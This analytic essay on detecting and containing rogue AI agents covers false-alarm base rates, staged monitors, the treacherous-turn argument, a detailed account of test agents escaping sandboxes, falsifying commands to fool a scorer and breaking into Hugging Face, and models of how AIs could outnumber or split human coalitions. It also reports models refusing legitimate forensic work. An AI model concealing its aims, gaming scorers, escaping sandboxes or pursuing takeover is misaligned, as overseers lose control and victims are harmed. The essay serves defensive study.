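More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, of which one is dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms and 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 real one.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. This is the base-rate problem. When dangerous runs are rare, even a small error rate on harmless runs produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every dangerous run instead of 99% of them would barely change the result, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications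 for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false-alarm rate is what limits such detectors. The problem appears even when attacks are fairly common. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, but about 92% of its alarms are false.

If each alarm in the invented example took ten minutes to check, the company would need 21 people working eight-hour days. Each would check about 48 alarms a day and see a real one roughly every three weeks. A tired reviewer could dismiss every alarm and nearly always be right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. It finds that safety is highest when reviewers are sent only some of the actions, because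 they tire and begin to approve whatever they see.

False alarms also make people who never look at the logs less willing to respond. A cloud provider that cut off a customer at every alarm would wrongly cut off about a thousand customers a day, and would soon abandon the policy. A minister who had twice shut down a data centre for nothing would probably demand much stronger evidence the third time, and the agent would keep growing while officials looked for that evidence.

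A second check can remove most of these false alarms if it is independent of the first. Suppose it is equally accurate and examines only the runs that the first detector flagged. It flags about one of the 1,000 false alarms and 99% of the real ones. An alarm that both checks raise is then real about half the time, up from one in a thousand. But the company now misses about 2% of dangerous runs instead of 1%.

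The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 a day would remain. That could easily happen with two monitors built on the same AI model. If the first check reads an agent's written logs, billing records would make a better second check, because an innocent programming task that looks suspicious in the logs is unlikely to also involve unexplained payments.

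Military warning systems already work in stages. Between 1977 and 1985, NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile alerts. Only 1,152 went on to a second stage, in which officers evaluated the threat (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). The first stage could be sensitive because it committed nobody to a military response.

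But checking takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research study, analyses policies for how long to wait before responding to signals, since acting on every one is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is more dangerous when the intruder is growing. Even a one-day check lets an agent that doubles every week grow by about 10%.

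Defenders can avoid some of this harm by acting in steps. A company could pause a single run at the first alarm, suspend the account after the second check, and ask other companies to act only once it had evidence of copies of the agent elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control, which it hopes will help policymakers judge when to intervene (Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*). If officials agreed on levels in advance, they would at least not have to argue about what counts as serious while an agent was spreading.

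### The concealment argument

The base-rate example depends on dangerous runs looking at least slightly different from harmless ones. An agent might have reason to remove that difference if it has an aim its developers would not accept and can predict that people would try to stop it if they found out. They would succeed while it is weak but might not later, so the agent serves its aim better by behaving well now and acting once it is strong. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system changes its behaviour a treacherous turn. The argument requires only that the system can plan and takes people's reactions into account, not that it has human-like malice or fear.

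If dangerous agents can recognise safety tests and behave well in them, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. For example, if one agent in ten is dangerous and every agent passes the test, one in ten of the agents that passed is still dangerous. The AI in Wasil and colleagues' scenario can tell when its developers are evaluating it, wins executives' trust with scientific breakthroughs, and attempts a takeover only when it is confident of winning. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers when monitoring appeared to be off, so at least part of this behaviour already occurs. Even without concealment, good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and tests on small groups of agents can mislead.

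One reply is that a weaker system might develop the wrong aims before it becomes good at hiding them, and its clumsy attempts would warn people about its successors. One of the specialists interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected the first rogue AIs to act strangely, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data, and mentioned an AI that had tried to submit made-up research to a public code repository. By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved in unexpected ways, according to Axios reporting cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter commentary *AI*.

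These episodes support the reply only in part. They show that current models often do things nobody asked for and that people can find out. But developers found some incidents only when they went looking, and OpenAI's monitor recorded no real case of coherent scheming. A model that breaks a rule to finish its task is a different problem from one that waits for months, so catching the first kind many times is weak evidence that anyone would catch the second. Developers could also make a dangerous aim harder to detect by training away the behaviour they can see, if the aim itself survived into the next model. And if ability rose sharply between two generations, developers might never see a version clumsy enough to catch.

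The other reply is that growth needs resources, and using them leaves traces. However well an agent hides its aims, it cannot run a million copies without chips and electricity, which someone owns. This argument is stronger for an agent that has escaped, though the traces help only if the owner of those resources can tell them from normal business, which the specialists doubted. It is weakest for an agent that people trust. In the 2024 scenario, the company gives its AI more compute because the AI asks for it and has earned it, so the traces are visible but nobody finds them suspicious. Detecting that kind of growth would require watching the humans, for instance by measuring how much of the agent's work they still check.

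An agent that hides by limiting itself to what an ordinary customer would use grows more slowly. In the timing model, halving its growth relative to its opponents would double the time it needs to catch up. During that time its developer might retrain or replace it, and a rival system might overtake it. The agent in Bollinger and colleagues' first example acts early because waiting would mean facing the next evaluation. Monitoring can therefore help even when it catches nothing, by making fast growth too risky. How much it helps depends on how soon the agent expects to lose its chance. If developers replace models often, the agent has more reason to act while it is still weak enough to stop.

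### Detection in wartime

All these methods assume that someone can access the machines and the records. Kempkey and colleagues consider situations where this access is missing in an August 2026 study of civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. They identify three difficulties. Regulators may have no reliable information about AI systems inside a conflict zone. If they see something wrong, they may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI caused it. And even if they are sure of the cause, there may be nobody with the undisputed authority or safe physical access to inspect the system or shut it down.

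War could also increase the number of systems that need watching. Armies that expect a decisive advantage from AI may deploy it before testing it properly, and systems from several sides may interact in ways nobody predicted. An agent that broke into a power company's network would prompt an investigation in peacetime, but during a war the victim would probably blame the enemy and might retaliate.

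Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study. It applies only if the smaller powers and armed groups in such wars obtain very capable AI, and the researchers don't forecast when that might happen. They also note that satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public sources could make conflict zones easier to observe. In that case the main difficulty would be intervening. Even if analysts abroad located the data centre an agent was using, two armies might be fighting over the road to it.

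## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of detection and response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off for the test. Both companies later published detailed accounts, and outside investigators read many of the agents' records, so it is unusually easy to see when each warning appeared and how people responded.

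### Warnings inside OpenAI

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 12 May an agent requested a missing file by leaving a note on an internal service that supplies agents with software. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. Around 26 May, agents used the same service to reach the internet, and an internal team saw an agent posting messages and going online without permission. OpenAI describes no response to what the team saw.

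On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff may have taken the alert for a false alarm because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

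The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the service and it failed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July brought the responders back, and this time they found an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. But the leaders of incident response did not realise what the message board meant, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

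Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. About 1,200 of them used it over the next few days, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They first obtained internal data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July. By early Sunday they had administrator access to several groups of its machines.

OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its own data.

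*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, how the company discovered it was responsible for the intrusion. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. A day later, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder.

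Each company had part of the evidence about where the attack came from. Hugging Face's investigators had even come across the address of OpenAI's software service. The two companies first made contact three days before they compared credentials. Uncertainty about the source could have been dangerous in other circumstances. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thinks the result would have been an international crisis.

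### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

Hugging Face was the weaker party. It did not know which model it was facing, and the worst of the attack came over a weekend. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to work out what the intruder had done.

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. The IT firm noze, later summarising the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, writes that several security tools produced signals during the attack but the system did not raise their urgency as it should have. The security training organisation SANS adds that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part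 of the Attack* says the AI tools did connect the signals but never alerted the on-call staff. The accounts disagree on whether the software pieced the attack together in time, but both noze and TechTrenches blame the alerting. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The second use of AI went better. The attacking agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the whole log. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish an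 investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

This analysis mattered for containment because the agents had scrambled much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face identified after decoding them. Any stolen password that the simple search missed could have let the agents back in.

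Hugging Face then closed the weaknesses the agents had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's computing environment that they were using as a base. The last agent action it recorded was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its staff had cut network access. Hugging Face could stop the agents without being better at hacking than they were, because it controlled the machines and credentials they depended on, and Modal controlled their base.

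### How much of this was containment

The attack had already weakened considerably before the lockout. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR and the research firm Redwood Research. They found that a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on Sunday 12 July. They think an unexpected outside process probably killed these runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no decision to stop them, so the stoppage looks like luck.

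The actions Hugging Face recovered give a rough idea of the effect of the runs ending. By noze's count, there were 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday before the lockout, so the pace fell from about 320 an hour to 162 and then 79. At Saturday's pace, the agents would have taken nearly 12,000 actions between the end of the runs and the lockout. Hugging Face recovered at most about 5,000 from that period, though some may be missing from its logs.

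But the remaining agents were still gaining access. In those 37 hours they took credentials for production databases, joined Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code. The attack shrank when the other runs ended, but the remaining agents were removed from Hugging Face's systems only when the company locked them out. Some of them did not recognise the lockout when their passwords stopped working. One concluded that a service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

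The lockout protected only Hugging Face. At OpenAI, the agents regained administrator control of the software service on the morning of 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back in. Gruetzemacher describes this danger of containing a threat without neutralizing it. OpenAI took until the end of the month to neutralize this one. It reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

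The incident was also an easier test of detection and response than an agent copying itself across the internet would be. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to copy the models' weights. The agents' programs at Hugging Face depended on models running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point by stopping its own test.

### Where the time went

The table gives the main delays, calculated from the times in OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's timeline.

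| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see messages and internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in (20 July) | about 55 days |
| Alert about scanning (27 June) | First data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 days |
| Rebuilt software service goes online (6 July) | Agents reach the internet again (8 July) | 47 hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | Last recorded action there (13 July) | 58 hours |
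| First data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | Alert at OpenAI (19 July) | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI (19 July) | OpenAI starts stopping the runs (same day) | 5½ hours |

The longest delays came before anyone thought there was an emergency. On 27 June, two weeks before the first theft, OpenAI had an alert and knew its cause. But it had not occurred to the staff that agents in separate runs might be working together, so that stopping one run or repairing one weakness would not be enough. On 5 July they acted quickly, but the agents were back within two days. Extra time would have helped little unless someone had used it to ask why the agents were leaving messages.

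Responders moved much faster once they understood what they were looking at. But in the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines their sandbox ran on.

OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on its internal coding agents and mostly left out research runs like these. The company estimates that its new monitor would have detected the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after learning which behaviour to look for. A page on 10 July would also have come almost two weeks after the June alert, which reached the right people but did not stop the run.

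### Records the agents had altered

Investigators need reliable records to reconstruct an incident like this, but some of these records were false. In at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could have missed more careful fakes.

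The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were also trying to fool people. The agents didn't alter their written reasoning, although it often described the deception openly. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered commands in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its statement refers to different records. Such tampering is another reason for a second check that doesn't rely on the agents' logs.

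The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from data the company selected or collected for them. They could not query the research model, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though they report that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. They caught Sol making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

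Their work also concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI is therefore the main source on its own decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

### Whether this was the last clear warning

After the investigation, Cotra gave a personal opinion that the incident was a major warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger, and that it might be the last one. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a route its developers did not intend, was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In this incident, more than a thousand agents ran projects lasting days to deceive a scorer and cover their tracks. Cotra felt this was more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company.

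Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment inside their developer within about six months, by early 2027. Such agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the developer would hand more of its work to the agents until they effectively controlled the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

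The agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people, though Cotra thought they easily could have. A later group might hide, and then there would be no clear warning. The halfway figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but the argument about hiding doesn't depend on it.

The less alarming reading starts from the agents' goal of passing a test. Within hours of meeting on the message board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never actually read the transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

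OpenAI also describes the circumstances as a rare combination. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents also had far more time to think than OpenAI's customers can buy. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems was a simulation that changed nothing, and that it "wasn't trying to break things".

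The agents' behaviour after the lockout also fits this reading. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would probably have looked for another way in, but some of these agents waited or reported that their passwords had expired.

Yet to get a better score, they had collected things a power-seeking agent would want, including administrator control, other people's passwords and ways to falsify records. Containment has to deal with agents that gain these things, whatever their motive. OpenAI also found that agents probed the systems around them more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model, because doing so sometimes earned them a reward, so the behavior was not entirely a fluke of one test. The hundredfold drop is reassuring, but it applies to products, and the newest and least tested models run first in research, often without those protections.

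Knowing that a victim is real may not restrain such models either. In another test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

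The evidence supports the milder account of these agents' aims. It is much less reassuring about what agents with other aims could do, and Cotra's warning was mostly about such agents.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI announced in August that, after the attack, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and a stricter monitoring system. Detectors that use little compute now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators, much like the staged alarms at NORAD. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute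 used by the work it covers.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The monitor reads a model's written reasoning, among other things. Research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

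OpenAI began a second, wider pause after a research model gained limited internet access, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This incident was milder than the July attack, which was therefore not literally the last warning. Cotra's worry still stands, though, because an agent that hid successfully would leave no incident to report.

Since then, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. The company described these changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), along with a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a step that took hours on 19 July. Under the August rules, the alert and the staff's check can together take an hour before anyone gives that order, so nearly all the remaining delay comes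 from noticing a problem and deciding to halt the job.

In October, Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

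In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so the tip probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A faster way to halt the model would not have helped, because Claude had sent the tip long before anyone looked for it.

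## When many weaker agents can defeat a stronger one

Hugging Face could lock out its intruders because it controlled the machines they had broken into. A coalition may be unable to lock out an agent that has its own machines, and would then have to overpower it. Whether it could do so depends on how far numbers can make up for quality, and on whether the weaker parties join the fight and stay in it.

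### Numbers against quality

In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations for how two forces wear each other down. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Suppose there are R weak agents, each destroying r enemies per unit of time, and G strong agents, each destroying g. Their numbers then fall at the rates

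dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, R can never reach zero, so the weak agents win. The strength of each side is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because each extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target to destroy.

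In a series of one-on-one duels, extra units add no firepower while they wait their turn. A side's strength is then its units' quality multiplied by their number, which is the linear law. The law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does.

If 1,000 agents of quality 1 fight 100 agents of quality q, the square law gives the thousand a strength of 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the hundred a strength of q × 100² = 10,000q, so the thousand win if q is below 100. If the hundred can instead catch them in ten separate groups of 100, each group has a strength of only 100² = 10,000. The ten groups together have 100,000, so the thousand win only if q is below 10. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal parts divides its total strength by N. Under the linear law, the thousand win if q is below 10 whether they are united or not, because 1,000 × 1 equals 100 × 10.

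| How they fight | The thousand win if q is below | Result if q = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, all together | 100 | The thousand win with about 707 left |
| Square law, ten groups in turn | 10 | The hundred win with about 89 left |
| Linear law, together or in groups | 10 | The hundred win with 80 left |

If q is between 10 and 100, the weaker side can win only by fighting together under conditions where the square law holds. Under that law, if only half of the thousand turn up, they have a quarter of the strength, and the limit on q falls from 100 to 25.

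But fighting together may not be enough. MacKay considers a few very effective units facing a crowd. The few can always find a target, while most of the crowd cannot engage them. In his equations for this case, with q at 50, the crowd of a thousand is reduced to about 82 by the time the hundred effective units have lost half their number. This is close to a linear-law battle, even though everyone is on the field at once.

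### Which law fits a conflict over computers and money

Lanchester's equations do not fit real battles well. Researchers have tried to fit more general versions to the fighting at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary so much that these models are of little use for predicting any particular battle. Analysts still build on the equations. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to drones attacking a layered defence. For containment, the equations are mostly useful for showing which conditions help the larger side.

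Greater numbers can help more when there is room for everyone to fight at once. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes a formula that behaves like the square law for small forces and approaches the linear law for large ones, as the fighting changes from all-on-all to duels. Terrain can have the same effect. Lymbery and colleagues tested this in simulated game battles and then with real ants, in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023). Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants when the ground was complex. Lymbery explains in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that tunnels and difficult terrain make it harder for a large army to surround its opponents.

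A computer network has a lot of difficult terrain in this sense. A thousand security engineers cannot all work on one compromised server, so defending it may be closer to a duel. But networks also break assumptions that both laws share. Deleting a copy of an agent does it little harm if the weights survive elsewhere, whereas a soldier's death is permanent. One engineer's patch can protect a million machines, but an attacker can still get in through a single machine where it wasn't installed. Attackers can also use captured machines against the defenders. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) combines Lanchester's equations with a model of epidemics because malicious software spreads through a force during the fighting.

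Lanchester's model of battle fits economic conflict even less well, since companies compete for customers, chips and ideas without destroying one another's staff. But companies can still be weakened by division. In Kokotajlo's model of hoarded research, the leader stayed ahead only because its nine rivals kept their discoveries from one another.

Acting together is probably an advantage even if neither law holds. If ten cloud providers cut off a rogue agent in the same hour, it loses all ten at once. If they act one at a time over ten days, it can move its copies to the providers that have not acted yet. Nobody knows how large that advantage is, and whether the limit is 10 or 100 could decide the outcome.

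### The stronger side may also be the larger one

In the worked example, the weaker side has ten times as many agents, but an AI could remove that advantage by copying itself. If the hundred strong agents became a thousand, they would win under either law with any q above 1.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was the first to make this argument in full. He assumed AI systems only about as capable as remote workers and asked how many there would be, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined an AI far smarter than any person.

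His numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's earlier estimates of the computation such a system would need. Training it takes about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever built the system could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines, and could find ways to run more copies on each machine.

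Karnofsky thought a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere to run where people could not switch them off, such as servers rented by human allies, or a company's own servers with records falsified to show the AIs doing their jobs. He expected a fairly modest amount of safe property to be enough for them to expand from. This is the weakest part of the argument, and he partly recognised that by calling his account of it speculative. Hundreds of millions of copies need many data centres and a great deal of power, which are hard to hide, and a small site would hold far fewer copies.

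Karnofsky used 2036 as an early date for such a system. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the machines used to train a very powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, at least on work that does not have to wait for the physical world.

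The largest group of cooperating agents that a company has described in detail was much smaller. In September 2026, OpenAI used a system of AI agents to settle a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

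Ten thousand agents is about 1/30,000 of Karnofsky's 300 million, but it is more than most companies employ, and these agents worked on one problem for days. OpenAI's staff did some of the coordination. They chose the problem, moved agents onto it from other problems, and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves on a message board without such help, though only about 1,200 of them used it. Nobody has shown that thousands of agents could run a long campaign against opposition without people directing them.

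Unlike the size of a human army, the number of copies an AI can run depends directly on its compute. Halving its compute roughly halves that number, which under the square law leaves it with about a quarter of its strength. A coalition that controls chips and electricity can therefore reduce the number of copies it faces without having to defeat any of them.

### Barnett's case against a violent takeover

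Karnofsky also addressed the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none of them could dominate. He thought this balance of power would not help if the AIs shared aims that differed from people's and were willing to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the AIs' total strength compared with that of people.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, disputes the assumption that AIs would unite. In an outline posted for discussion, he argued that a single AI, or a unified set of AIs, is unlikely to take over the world by violence, especially while people are still in charge. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

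Barnett argued that although wealth among individuals, revenue among businesses and power among nations are all very unequal, one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. AI systems would come from competing projects and differ in their later training, even when they started from the same model. He saw no strong reason for copies to unite automatically, since each might care about its own situation. He expected AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see power concentrating and could respond before the harm was extreme.

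He then argued that an AI able to take over would usually have better options than doing so. War uses up resources and can be lost. An AI that wanted more of something could work, trade and get rich under existing laws. If people were as weak as Karnofsky feared, they would pose little threat, and an AI would gain little by defeating them.

Several readers objected. One asked why Barnett had left out power among biological species, where humans hold nearly all of it. The same reader pointed out that the losses from a war on Earth might look trivial to an AI that expected to use the solar system's resources afterwards, and that people would remain a threat as long as they could build new AIs with different aims. Another reader thought that AIs with an advantage might expect to lose it soon, for instance because developers were about to replace them, and so might have to use it quickly. That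 would leave little time to negotiate a peaceful transfer of so much power. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and found it much stronger than the usual arguments for a sudden takeover. He suggested giving AIs legal rights so that they would have less reason to band together.

The July incident counts against part of Barnett's case. Agents did begin to coordinate well before they could threaten the world, as he expected, but the OpenAI staff who saw the signs did not understand them in time. His other argument, that AIs might prefer trade to war, is largely untested. It is also less reassuring than it seems, because an AI that trades can use what it earns to keep a coalition from forming.

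### Free-riding and waiting

Almost everyone would lose if a hostile AI took over, which is a strong reason to expect a coalition against it. A reader of Karnofsky's essay made this point and contrasted an AI takeover with civil wars, in which many people hope to gain from either side's victory. But people who share an interest in stopping the AI would still have to decide who should bear the burden of doing so.

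Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for. Suppose ten companies would each lose $100 million if an agent kept spreading, and any one of them could stop it by spending $10 million. Each would rather another company paid, which biologists and game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If each company stays out with probability x, acting saves a company a net $90 million compared with nobody acting. Staying out saves it $100 million unless the other nine also stay out, which happens with probability x⁹. A company is indifferent between the two when x⁹ = 0.1, so x is about 0.77. The chance that all ten stay out is then x¹⁰, or nearly 8%. Inaction is less likely with only two companies, because each would stay out 10% of the time and the chance that neither acts would be 1%.

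In the model, each company decides only once. In practice, companies could wait a day to see whether anyone else acted, and the agent would grow while they waited. Naming one company in advance that must act would remove this problem, provided that company was able to act.

A different problem arises when everyone's help is necessary. If an agent's copies run at three cloud providers and all three must cut it off, none of them can free-ride on the others. But a provider that acts alone loses a customer and achieves nothing, so each may hold back because it doubts the other two. Assurances would do little to stop free-riding, but they help here because each provider wants to act as long as it knows the others will.

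Delay and confusion can also defeat a large group whose members are all willing to take part. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of conflicts between groups of animals. Larger groups won more often than chance in 25 of them. Seven studies found no effect of size, and in one, on vervet monkeys, smaller groups won more often. The researchers also studied wild vervets in South Africa. Larger groups were more spread out, and a group was less likely to win when it was more spread out than its rival. The researchers suggest that theorists have paid too much attention to cheating and too little to the difficulty of coordinating.

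The review counts each of its 33 studies only as a yes or a no, so it cannot show how much difference an extra member makes. Its lesson for a coalition is still plausible, because forty governments have more power than four but may take weeks longer to agree, while the agent keeps growing. It could be better to start with a small coalition of those who control what the agent depends on and let others join later.

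### Buying off a member

The stronger agent can try to break up a coalition. Karnofsky imagined AIs recruiting people by threatening them, or by telling them honestly that the AIs would probably end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do". A government might also join the stronger side unasked because it expects that side to win and wants to be on good terms with it.

A game with three parties shows how strong the temptation to abandon a coalition can be. Strong, Left and Right are competing for a prize worth 100, and any two of them together can take it from the third. Strong is more powerful than either of the others alone. Left and Right agree to unite and take 50 each, which would leave Strong with nothing. Strong then offers Left 60 to change sides. If Left accepts, it gains 10, Strong keeps 40, and Right gets nothing.

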